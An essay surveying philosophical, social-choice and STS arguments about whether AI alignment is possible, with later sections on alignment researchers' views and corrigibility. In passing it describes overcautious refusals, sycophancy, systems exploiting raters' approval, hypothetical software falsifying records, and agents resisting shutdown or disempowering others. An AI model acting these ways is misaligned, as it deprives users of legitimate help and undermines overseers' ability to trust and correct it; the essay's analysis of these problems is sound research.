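The field of AI ethics fits Gallie's description quite well. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, which found that they converge on five principles, including justice and fairness, but diverge on what the principles mean and how to apply them. Some people think fairness concerns only how a system reaches its decisions, while others think it also concerns who gains and who loses. (Even among statistical definitions of fairness, computer scientists have proved that some popular ones conflict.)

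But people act on contested concepts all the time. A judge can rule on whether a dismissal was fair, and the ruling binds both parties even though the argument about fairness continues. Similarly, a hospital can adopt a "sickest first" rule without claiming that this is what fairness means. Patients can still call the rule unfair, and the hospital can change it. Gallie's idea is a good objection to a developer who claims to have settled what fairness is, or to a system so powerful that nobody can appeal against its decisions, but a machine that follows a rule people have adopted provisionally doesn't replace the concept.

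### Learning what people want from what they do

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who heads the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, thinks that critics who ask whose values will go into the machine have misunderstood the plan. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels reports Russell's reply to an essay that made this complaint. Russell says that nobody he knows in alignment believes in a single universal set of values to install, and he considers "putting in values" a mistake that developers should avoid. He proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, and remain uncertain about their predictions. This would require a separate model for each of billions of people, but Russell points out that Facebook already keeps more than two billion profiles.

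Russell also argues that moral dilemmas matter less to safety than critics suppose, because a machine could resolve most of them wrongly without causing a catastrophe. This is a good answer for people who mainly worry about extinction. Those who disagree about which six patients should get the cancer drug can still agree that the system should not poison all ten. It is a weaker answer to Spizzirri, who objects that Russell's machine would assume a person has a utility function and be uncertain about which one.

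The proposal also depends on inferring preferences from behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's preferences. They represent a person as a reward function *R*, which scores how much she wants each thing, and a planner *p*, which turns her wants into actions, mistakes included. Her behaviour is *p*(*R*). A machine can observe the behaviour, but it has to infer both *R* and *p*.

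Suppose the chief pharmacist keeps the shelves well stocked but tends to run out of insulin at Christmas. At least four explanations fit everything she does:

- She wants patients to have their drugs, and plans well apart from some forgetfulness before holidays.
- She wants patients to go without, and is so bad at getting what she wants that she nearly always achieves the opposite.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, including running out of insulin, and plans perfectly.
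- She wants nothing at all and follows a fixed routine.

The pharmacist who wants patients to go without has the reward function −*R* and a planner that pursues the opposite of any goal it is given, so the two reversals cancel out and her behaviour is the same. The pharmacist who wants to do exactly what she does has a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever action she takes in each situation and 0 to any other.

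Watching her for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what she would do in every situation. This underdetermination is stronger than Arvan's, which arises because researchers can observe only a few situations. Asking her would not help either, because her answers are behaviour too. A woman who always defeats her own purposes would also say that she wants patients to have their drugs.

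A preference for simplicity does not help here either, although it did against Arvan's most contrived alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning the sensible explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. No explanation can be much simpler than the fixed routine, because every explanation must contain enough information to produce her behaviour, and the routine contains almost nothing more. These results hold for programming languages that can express such operations briefly. They conjecture but do not prove that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the routine, citing the number and variety of human biases.

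A machine that chose the wrong explanation could do great harm. Whatever it did, its shortfall would be at least half the worst possible under some reward function consistent with the evidence.

Yet people routinely judge one another's motives, and they often agree. Nobody who sees the pharmacist run out of insulin, for example, concludes that she hates diabetics. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others probably want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, and they see the theorem as a reason to build some of them into the machine and "no reason for despair". Both worked on the paper at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Armstrong was also affiliated with Yudkowsky's institute, so this impossibility result came from inside the alignment community.

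Nobody knows how many such assumptions a machine would need. If it assumed that people do better than chance at getting what they want, it could rule out the explanation that the pharmacist always fails to get what she wants, but not the explanation that she wants exactly what she does. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, favour models in which people make good use of limited time and mental resources. Such a model would predict some forgetfulness before a busy holiday, but would make a lifetime of self-defeating behaviour very unlikely.

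Parents manage something similar with their children. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, treats this as something of a proof of concept that people can align the values of other intelligent agents. LaCroix argues that robust alignment requires language, because language lets people communicate their goals as specifically as they need to, whereas some goals may be impossible to express in a programming language. But children have much the same brains as their parents, so they may start with many of the assumptions that somebody would have to supply to a machine. Language models have one advantage here because they learn from a huge amount of writing in which people explain what others meant and wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because somebody has to decide to treat those explanations as mostly correct, but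 that assumption is easy to make.

### Arrow's theorem and the committee that goes round in circles

Even a machine with exact information about what each person wanted would need a way to combine their wishes when a decision affected several of them. Suppose the three members of a hospital's ethics committee each rank three rules for allocating a cancer drug.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
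|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Youngest first | Sickest first | Longest wait first |
| Oncologist | Sickest first | Longest wait first | Youngest first |
| Patients' representative | Longest wait first | Youngest first | Sickest first |

The pharmacist and the representative prefer youngest-first to sickest-first. The pharmacist and the oncologist prefer sickest-first to longest-wait-first. The oncologist and the representative prefer longest-wait-first to youngest-first. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although each member's own ranking is consistent. Whichever rule the hospital adopts, there is another that two of the three members prefer. If the committee votes on two of the rules and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever chooses the order decides the outcome.

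In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. He considered methods that turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent ranking for the group, and he set two conditions. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. The group's ranking of A and B must also depend only on how its members rank those two, not on what they think of C, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow showed that with three or more options, the only methods that meet both conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always follows one particular person's preferences.

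*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) concludes from the theorem that no coherent definition of society's best interest is fair, consistent and non-dictatorial. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score well with that model. Mishra argues that no voting rule for combining the raters' preferences can meet all of Arrow's conditions. In Mishra's example, 55% of raters prefer the first answer to the second, 75% prefer the second to the third, and 70% prefer the third to the first. The second answer has the most first choices, but the first wins if the least popular answer drops out and its supporters' votes go to their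 next choice. (Mishra reports these two results the wrong way round.)

None of this prevents anyone from reaching a decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman, Russell and colleagues, 2024) treats Arrow's theorem as guidance on method. Its general lesson is to give up independence of irrelevant alternatives, which leaves many reasonable voting methods. In its example, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known methods each pick a different winner. One of these methods, the Borda count, gives an option two points for every first place and one for every second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. But if A drops out, B beats C by 13 votes to 10, so removing a losing option changes the winner.

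That is a real drawback, because a developer could influence the outcome by choosing which answers to show people. But RLHF already has it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF in effect uses a Borda count when raters differ in ways that the data do not record. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't show that RLHF must break down. Mishra's recommendation that developers disclose their voting rule is sensible, especially if some don't realise they have one. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), several studies have found that models trained with RLHF can give too little weight to minority groups.

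The problem does not arise for some questions. Arrow asked for a method that works for every possible set of rankings, but *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes how majority voting can be consistent when only certain kinds of rankings occur. If the committee is choosing between two, four and eight weeks' stock of morphine, for example, members will probably prefer amounts close to their own favourite, so nobody will put four weeks last. In that case, majority voting cannot produce a cycle if the number of voters is odd.

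Another response is to count how strongly people feel, which rankings leave out. Russell suggests that a machine maximising the sum of everyone's utilities would respect plural values automatically, because a choice that affected only one group would reflect only that group's values. Where groups conflict, he says, whoever decides must make trade-offs, whether that is a machine, the United Nations or God. He is right that trade-offs are unavoidable, but adding up utilities is morally disputed because it ignores how benefits are distributed, and it also requires a common scale for different people's feelings.

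A simpler solution is to stop looking for one answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes proposals to train a separate reward model for each section of the population. This works well when people can each have their own version of something, such as a chatbot's tone or its summary of a political dispute. It doesn't resolve conflicts over scarce resources, such as who gets a drug when ten courses are needed and only six are available.

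### Private choices and future populations

Mishra's other argument uses a theorem of the economist Amartya Sen. In Sen's best-known example, a prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose the other man to it. The lewd man would enjoy the book, but would enjoy the thought of the prude having to read it even more. If each man decides for himself, the lewd man reads the book and the prude does not. Yet both would prefer the prude to read it. Sen proved that no method of combining preferences can always both respect even two people's private choices and follow preferences that everyone shares.

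Mishra adapts the example to a chatbot's description of a political party, but the adaptation fails because one of the three answers satisfies every condition under the preferences Mishra assigns. Mishra also infers from the theorem that any system built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, but Sen's result is much weaker. The conflict in Sen's example arises because each man cares about what the other reads. An assistant that let everyone choose their own reading would violate only the requirement to follow unanimous preferences, and few people would object to that in such a case.

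Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets Arrow's theorem aside, partly because it assumes that nobody can compare different people's preferences, which may not hold for AI. He relies instead on theorems from population ethics, which pose a problem even if a machine knows exactly how well off everyone is. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts with a population in which everyone has an excellent life, say a welfare of 100 each. The first step makes these people slightly happier and adds a very large number of others whose lives are only just worth living, with a welfare of 1. This seems no worse, because nobody loses and the extra lives are worth living. The second step sets everyone's welfare to 2, which seems at least as good if there are enough extra people, because it removes a huge inequality. The third step raises everyone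 to 3, which is clearly better.

Together these steps imply that an enormous population at 3 is better than the original population at 100. But many people also believe that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as *any* number of lives barely worth living. No consistent ranking can satisfy this belief and accept all three steps. Learning the ranking from people would not help, because they would supply the same conflicting judgements. The problem applies to hospitals too, because a system that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests affects how long people live and how many children they have. People also disagree widely about the ideal future population. Vinding notes that some philosophers think it is zero, while many utilitarians think it is very large.

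Eckersley recommends that AI systems making high-stakes decisions remain uncertain about what is best. A system could leave some outcomes unranked, but it must then leave open at least two of the four comparisons in Arrhenius's argument, because any three determine the fourth. Or it could assign each ranking a probability. Every consistent ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a cycle of *n* judgements, that minimum is 1/*n*. An unsure system might ask for supervision, choose at random among the options with enough support, or do nothing, though Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal.

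He also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective will nearly always try to disempower others, while agents that are uncertain of their objective will tolerate others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. Alignment researchers helped him with the paper. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, he uses an impossibility theorem to argue for a different design.

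But if the hospital's system refers a hard case to the chief pharmacist, she cannot satisfy all four judgements either. The theorem limits any consistent ethical view, whether a person or a machine holds it. A definition of alignment that required a machine to satisfy all four would therefore set a standard that no person can meet.

### Fair procedures and agreed roles

Gabriel responds to moral disagreement by looking for a fair way to choose principles instead of trying to find the true moral theory. He argues that even someone who had found the true theory could not convince everyone by evidence and reasoning alone, and that building it into powerful machines would mean imposing it on people who did not accept it. He considers three procedures. Developers could use principles, such as human rights, that people already accept for different reasons. They could ask what people would choose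 from behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Or people could decide through discussion and voting.

Each has its difficulties. Rights against violence have wide support but don't help the hospital divide six courses of a drug among ten patients. A right to health care gives more guidance but has less support. People behind the veil would probably choose safety and opportunities for human control, but Gabriel thinks they would choose different principles for different kinds of AI. Voting can make a decision legitimate, but somebody has to choose the voting method, and Gabriel acknowledges that Arrow's problem may arise again in that choice.

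In practice, societies stop this regress by accepting some procedures without a vote. Most people, for example, obey laws made by parliaments whose electoral systems they never voted on. A procedure can be fair enough for people to accept its results without meeting all of Arrow's conditions, but it cannot satisfy the values of those who lose. Such a procedure therefore cannot align AI with everyone's values, though it offers more than letting developers decide alone.

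Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop using preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that a ranking of options leaves out people's reasons for it, and that people often construct their preferences from those reasons when they have to choose. They propose that each AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. The hospital's system would follow the standards of good pharmacy even if the chief pharmacist wanted to ignore them. Different systems would have different standards, so nobody would need to align a single machine with all of humanity.

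This makes the problem smaller, because people who disagree about justice often agree about what a pharmacist should do. But negotiations can fail, and a group can agree on something terrible. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, argues that alignment should start from a minimum set of non-negotiable requirements, and accepts that this would rule out a vast range of preferences people actually have. Somebody still has to choose those requirements. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to report who sets such limits and whether the limits suppress some groups' views more than others'. This would change current practice, since the audit of 94 alignment papers found little on whose values should count.

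## The STS case that alignment is the wrong kind of goal

Scholars in and around STS seldom try to prove that alignment is impossible in the way Arrow proved that no voting method meets his conditions. Such a proof needs exact conditions, and these scholars mostly doubt that anyone has said what condition an "aligned model" would have to meet. They think that much of the search for an aligned model is like trying to build a nutritious spoon. Nourishment depends on what people put in the spoon, so it would be odd to prove that no engineer can build a nutritious one.

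The STS case starts from the idea that every technological system is political, and that making one safe for everyone it affects takes public deliberation as well as engineering. STS scholars have held this view for more than four decades, according to *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019). Philosophers and computer scientists have since applied the idea to AI in several ways, some of which leave much more room for alignment than others.

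### Safety depends on how people use a model

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024) applies the reasoning of their phishing example to disinformation. If a developer trained a model to refuse every request to write something false, someone who wanted to discourage vaccination could still ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. This might well work better than lying. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times as much as false content did.

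They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of requests from one account, which give an investigator far more information than is available to the model in a single request.

They allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce them. The essay originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that the model lacks information about whether the person consented. Many developers make their models refuse all nudes and can accept that limitation, but few customers would want a model that refused to write emails.

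Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that developers should sometimes intervene in the model and sometimes elsewhere, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The original essay's exceptions already allow for most of this. A bigger limitation is that the essay's argument depends on the model seeing only a small part of what its user is doing. A more intelligent model still couldn't judge an attachment it never sees. But an AI agent that writes the email, builds the web page behind the link and collects the passwords has seen the whole fraud. The argument therefore gets weaker as people hand over more of each job to the system.

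### Systems built for every purpose

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, object to the goal of building AGI at all. In their 2024 article "The TESCREAL Bundle", they argue that engineers can use standard methods to test a system with a specific application, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. The hospital's engineers can list what the drug-supply software must do and under what conditions, and then check the software against that list. No such list exists for a machine meant to do any task in any circumstances.

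AGI doesn't even have an agreed definition. In its account of the argument, the organisation Globaia lists four definitions from people who build AGI or write about it. OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while another definition requires it to have its own thoughts, worries and feelings. A machine with no feelings could therefore meet the first definition but not the second.

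However, testers can look for particular failures without a complete specification. A medical school can't list everything a good doctor should do, but it can fail a student who keeps getting doses wrong. In a discussion of the forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a reader made the related point that if a metal rod in a car meets a safety standard, it would be just as safe had nobody written the standard. The reader added that using the rod without a standard would be foolish, and doing the equivalent with a superintelligent AI would be insane.

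So the lack of a specification affects what people can know about a system and whether they should use it, but it doesn't make the system unsafe. Gebru and Torres's argument is therefore close to the claim that no amount of testing can show a system to be aligned. The lack of a specification is also a good reason to follow their advice, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises as concentrating on well-defined and well-scoped systems.

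Their better-known claim is historical. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, describes the article as tracing the values behind AGI to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. It says that the people building AGI use the language of safety while their systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power. If that is right, it is a reason to distrust the people who set the goal, but it cannot show that the goal is impossible. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) also warns that critics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating its supporters' ideas as more uniform than they are, and the four definitions are evidence of how much those ideas differ.

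### Aligned for whom, and at what cost

LaCroix borrows a framework from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. Delegation to an AI system can go wrong because the system's objective is a poor substitute for what the principal wants, because the principal cannot check what the system is doing, or because there are several principals who want different things. Fixing one of these problems may leave the others untouched or make them worse. For example, if the hospital consults more groups of patients, writing down an objective may become harder.

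Software that predicts where crimes will happen has all three problems. It is supposed to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crimes, so developers train it on past arrests, which largely reflect where the police have been. The police use its predictions to send more officers to those neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests, and developers train the next version on the new arrests. Residents usually know little about how the software works and have little power to change it. A police chief who judges it by the department's goals might reasonably call it aligned, and residents with different goals might reasonably disagree.

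LaCroix therefore wants people to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to align it. On this view, talking of "solving" alignment is a category mistake, because alignment is a class of problems that arise to different degrees. Complete alignment, in every respect and with everyone who matters, is "incoherent" for sufficiently complex systems.

But a property can depend on a relation and still be definite. Whether a key fits depends on the lock, and whether software does what the chief pharmacist intends depends on the pharmacist, yet both questions have answers. Complete alignment with people who disagree is also better described as unattainable than as incoherent. The hospital knows what it would mean for all ten patients to get the cancer drug, but it has only six courses. LaCroix also calls perfect alignment impossible "even in principle", which can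 be true only if "perfect alignment" means something. Much of the argument therefore belongs with the claims about conflicting values, although its conclusion sounds more radical.

LaCroix also argues that for complex goals nobody can measure *how* misaligned a system is, even in principle. If we had a reliable metric of the gap between an objective and the true goal, we could use it to write a better objective. This overlooks measurements that arrive too late to be used in the objective. At the end of the year, the hospital can count the patients who went without a drug. The software could not have used that count when it placed the orders, but the hospital can use it to improve the next version and then count again. However, the count won't show whether the right patients went without, and LaCroix's doubt is reasonable for judgements like that.

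Under this framework, alignment should get harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. LaCroix's example of an easy case is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has a narrow target and few people with a direct stake in it. LaCroix accepts that systems like this lend themselves to alignment without further qualification, so "aligned" can describe a system after all, at least when its job is small enough.

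### Disputes that need a political decision

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz illustrate their argument with a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the service to search a database of arrest photographs for members of Congress. The service wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommends for such a high-risk task.

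Dobbe and colleagues think Amazon and the ACLU meant different things by protecting people. Amazon judged the service by the settings it had agreed with its customers. The ACLU thought it unacceptable for the police to misidentify people and correct the mistake afterwards, whatever the manual recommended. More testing would not have settled which was right.

The later version, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), traces such disputes to vagueness in what people want a system to do. Some proposals assume that there is a correct ranking of values we don't yet know. Others attribute the vagueness to imprecise language, or hold that the values cannot be compared at all. Dobbe and colleagues instead follow the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but people can still compare them. Taste and nutrition have no common unit,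 but someone on a diet can sensibly choose a banana over a doughnut by committing to a goal. When a choice affects many people, Dobbe and colleagues want them to make the commitment together and to have ways to dissent while developers design, train and deploy the system.

This criticism came partly from people close to alignment research. *Tom Gilbert Article to Appear in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a notice from Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), presented the paper as a way to address technical misspecification through new forms of feedback from the people affected.

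The Rekognition case is good evidence that somebody has to choose a standard and that the choice is political. But once they have chosen one, whether the service meets it is a question of fact. If Amazon and the ACLU had agreed on the photographs, the threshold and an acceptable number of false matches, either could have run the test. The abstract of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* goes further, proposing deliberation as the goal of AI safety as well as the procedure for achieving it. That is harder to accept, because a hospital could hold excellent public meetings about rationing and then install software that ignored their decisions.

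### The audit of 94 alignment papers

The best evidence of how alignment researchers treat values comes from *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, by Andrew Smart, Shazeda Ahmed, Abeba Birhane and three colleagues, including researchers at Google. They began with four papers on training AI with human feedback, each cited more than 1,000 times, and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by citation count and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94.

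Five of the six then read the papers, with two readers for each paper, and answered 13 questions about each one, choosing between two answers and "not applicable". The questions included whether the paper treats value as one thing or many, whether it says whose values it means, and whether its account of values is "thin" (a matter of calculation) or "thick" (set in the life of a particular society). They had assumed that papers on value alignment would say what values are, but so few did that the readers added a question about it after an early round of reading.

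| What the readers looked for | Finding | How often two readers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A definition or description of values | 79% give none | 75% |
| Values as measurable | 90% treat them so | 89% |
| Preferences or principles | 82% use preferences, 9% principles | 86% |
| Whose values | 91% name no specific group | 80% |
| Utility maximisation | 87% use it | 84% |
| Thin or thick account | 66% thin, 3% thick | 53% |
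| Values as fixed or changing | 53% treat them as fixed | 51% |

Smart and colleagues put overall agreement between readers at around 85%, but the 15 figures they report average about 70%. The findings about measurement, preferences and utility are fairly solid, but the one about fixed values is not, because two readers of the same paper gave different answers about half the time. Smart and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to the difficulty of reducing subtle questions to two or three possible answers, and they don't present the rubric as an objective survey.

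The audit also found that researchers say little about the people who rate a model's answers. Only 29 papers gave the number of raters, which was usually under 100, although one used 13,000. Smart and colleagues also say that 77% of the papers with human raters left the number out. The two figures can't both be right, because 29 papers would then be the remaining 23% of about 126, and there were only 94. Some researchers had replaced human raters with language models, which are cheaper and faster. Smart and colleagues call this "alignment without humans", and it is awkward for a field that claims to serve human values.

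The audit sampled papers that cite work on human feedback, which made some of its results likely from the start. Anyone who uses RLHF already relies on preferences and utility maximisation, and Smart and colleagues make this point about utility. The sample could easily miss papers about detecting deception or limiting what a system can do. The audit therefore describes one large branch of alignment research, up to 2024.

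Several researchers in the sample deliberately set aside the question of values. One group, studying how weak supervisors might train stronger models, wrote "No need to solve human values", meaning they hoped to avoid catastrophe without first settling the philosophical questions. The developers of an early instruction-following model admitted that they had aligned it with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own raters and researchers. Neither choice is a mistake if the aim is alignment with somebody's intentions. It becomes a problem when a company sells the result as aligned with human values. Smart and colleagues say that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because of such a claim, which nobody had independently evaluated.

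They don't conclude that alignment is impossible, and they invite anthropologists and other social scientists to help. Their findings show that many researchers have left their target undefined, which is weaker than showing that nobody could define one.

### What training on human feedback leaves out

*Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) examines the three qualities in its title, which developers often try to give chatbots through RLHF. The researchers who introduced them in 2021 chose them partly because they were "simple and memorable", and warned that whoever deployed an AI would have to take responsibility for how they defined alignment. For a later paper, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

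The qualities also conflict. A chatbot that helps with everything will help with crimes, while an overcautious one may refuse to explain how to kill a process on a Linux computer. It might also refuse to tell a story about a trans person, and that refusal can itself be hurtful. Raters may also reward the wrong things. In one experiment, they preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

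Raters also like answers that match their own opinions, so training on their preferences encourages sycophancy. In one test, models got much worse at simple arithmetic after a user asserted that 1 + 1 = 956446. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues add that raters, often in precarious jobs, have reason to give the answers they think their mostly Western employers want. The resulting chatbot may spread those values to people who don't share them.

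Some of the criticisms are weaker than others. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that asking which of two answers is *less* harmful accepts some harm. But if one answer is harmless, it should win the comparison. They also argue that a language model cannot honestly express uncertainty because it cannot introspect. But we can check expressed uncertainty without introspection, just as we can check whether it rains on 80% of the days for which a weather forecast gives an 80% chance.

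Sycophancy is a real fault, but it is hard to use as evidence that alignment has no clear meaning. In the arithmetic example, everyone can agree that the model should not abandon correct sums to please a user. The example therefore shows that a popular method can fail by a clear standard.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues apply what the safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls the curse of flexibility to general-purpose models. Software can do far more than its developers can specify or check, so "nobody understands what the software should do or even what it should not do". They recommend smaller models with limited purposes, and feedback from raters who have seen what an answer leads to. They also want developers to judge how a whole system behaves in use instead of scoring a model's outputs. Finally, they ask for systems whose behaviour is *provably* safe in the setting where they are used,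 a demanding technical goal that assumes people can say what safe behaviour would be.

Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues made a stronger claim in an earlier version of the paper, *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024), where they called value alignment "an impossible task, if seen from a purely technical point of view". They argued that no set of techniques could suit every community and situation, and that collecting training data covering them all was virtually impossible. In the 2025 version, the same passage drops the word "impossible" and calls value alignment "misconceived" if people approach it as mostly technical, which is easier to defend.

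### What good institutions would still need

Suppose the hospital did everything these critics ask. Patients, nurses and pharmacists elect a council, the council publishes its rules for rationing, and anyone can appeal. If the drug-supply software then falsifies its records to hide a preference for one supplier, every faction on the council has a reason to object. A model that deceives its operators is a problem whether or not they govern democratically. LaCroix's framework allows for this, because operators can lack the information to check a system even when they agree about its objective.

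A critic could answer that institutions have always dealt with deceit through audits, inspections and rules about who can see the records. Those will help with software too, but an auditor needs a way to find out what the software is doing, which is partly a technical problem. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that many proposals for regulating advanced AI fail to confront the technical realities of creating it safely. For example, if a system could do serious harm while its developers were still testing it, rules about how customers use it would come too late.

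The council's decisions also depend on the software following them. If it votes to treat the sickest patients first, somebody has to get the system to follow that rule, including in cases the council never discussed. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes alignment in roughly this way, as "robust reasonable compliance" rather than love of humanity. LaCroix similarly argues that even if everyone accepts a decision procedure as fair, the system's objective may fail to capture the decision, and people may be unable to check what the system does.

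The best reply is that an obedient AI system helps whoever gives it orders. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite the view that asking whether AI is safe or fair misses the point, and that we should ask how it shifts power. Perfectly compliant software would obey a corrupt hospital director just as it would an elected council, so technical progress could make things worse where institutions are bad. This is a serious objection to working on compliance alone, but it can't show that compliance is impossible, because it assumes that engineers can achieve it.

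Much of the STS case is that alignment is not enough, rather than that it is the wrong goal. The Conversation's *What is AI alignment?* complains that alignment is not well defined, and that a superintelligent AI could meet goals such as preventing human extinction and still do immense harm. The second complaint is persuasive because the goal is clear enough that we can imagine a machine achieving it in a terrible world. The more careful critics often limit their claims with the word "alone". Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can fix safety at the level of the model alone, LaCroix denies that technical design alone can solve alignment, and Dobbe and colleagues say that mathematical formalism alone cannot resolve vagueness. An alignment researcher could accept all three statements and still have reason to continue their work.

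To conclude from this that alignment is impossible, a critic would have to show that the narrower questions have no answers either, even when they specify whose intentions count and for what task. Showing this looks hopeless for AlphaFold or a limit on morphine doses. The claim is more plausible for "Does this chatbot act well?" when the chatbot has hundreds of millions of users across every country, because there may be no agreed standard and nobody with the authority to set one. "Does this chatbot lie to the people who run it?" is just as general a question, but people with very different values could agree on what would count as a yes.

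## The alignment community's case that the problem is hard but solvable

Eliezer Yudkowsky forecasts disaster but thinks alignment is possible in principle. In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), he says human scientists could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and could try again after every mistake.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with an example from machine learning. For decades, most neural networks used sigmoid functions, which are complicated and pass training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers eventually switched to a much simpler function, ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. They could have used it earlier. He thinks that alignment has simple, robust solutions too, but that people will still be using the equivalent of sigmoids when they build the first dangerous system.

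Yudkowsky thinks practising on weaker systems is of limited help, because he expects some problems to appear for the first time in systems that are already dangerous, when nobody may survive to learn from a mistake. He also expects a deadline, because he thinks five other developers will be able to destroy the world about two years after the first one can.

A pessimist has good reason to distinguish "too hard to do in time" from "impossible", because they call for different responses. Slowing down could save people if they mainly lack time and second chances, but if nobody could ever align a superintelligence, a century of research would be wasted and the only safe course would be never to build one. Yudkowsky doesn't prove that the simple solutions exist, however. ReLU is only an analogy, and people can be wrong to think there is a solution they haven't found yet, as those who tried to build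 perpetual motion machines were.

### One design that is good enough

The Cambridge researchers replied to Alfonseca and colleagues that a developer needs only one design that works. That design also has to be useful. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge does nothing dangerous, but it won't stop another company from building something dangerous six months later. He therefore wants an aligned system powerful enough to prevent that, though it is uncertain whether such a system is possible.

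An aligned system does not have to be perfect. Yudkowsky would count alignment as solved if anyone survived, and he thinks a developer who achieved that could probably cut the risk of killing everyone to below 5% with only slightly more effort. By this standard, it hardly matters that no machine can satisfy everyone's values.

Whether approximate alignment is enough depends on how the system's optimisation affects its errors. If a hospital's software slightly overestimates the demand for bandages, a few boxes go unused. But if human raters tend to approve of confident answers, a system that maximises approval will seek out the cases where confidence fools them. Yudkowsky argues that a powerful system could kill its raters even if it had learned exactly what they reward. Nobody has shown that errors stay small in a system that searches very hard for the highest score.

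### Systems that accept correction

Another answer to imperfect values is to build a system that lets people change them. Alignment researchers call this corrigibility, and *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* recounts that they have stressed its importance for about a decade. If the hospital's system gives too little weight to pain relief, the chief pharmacist can correct it, and again when the hospital's views change. Nobody has to write down a final list of values, a task Spizzirri and Vinding think is impossible.

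A system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". Researchers at his institute tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself. He compares training a system for corrigibility, or willingness to be corrected, to teaching a system that is good at arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn the exception, but he expects the training to fail on unfamiliar problems.

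*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) offers a formula for scoring a system's choices. In the simplest version, a system that has thought of an action can wait for a person's approval, disable its off switch and act at once, or shut itself down. The formula scores it on five things, in descending order of weight: waiting, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes, and doing its job well.

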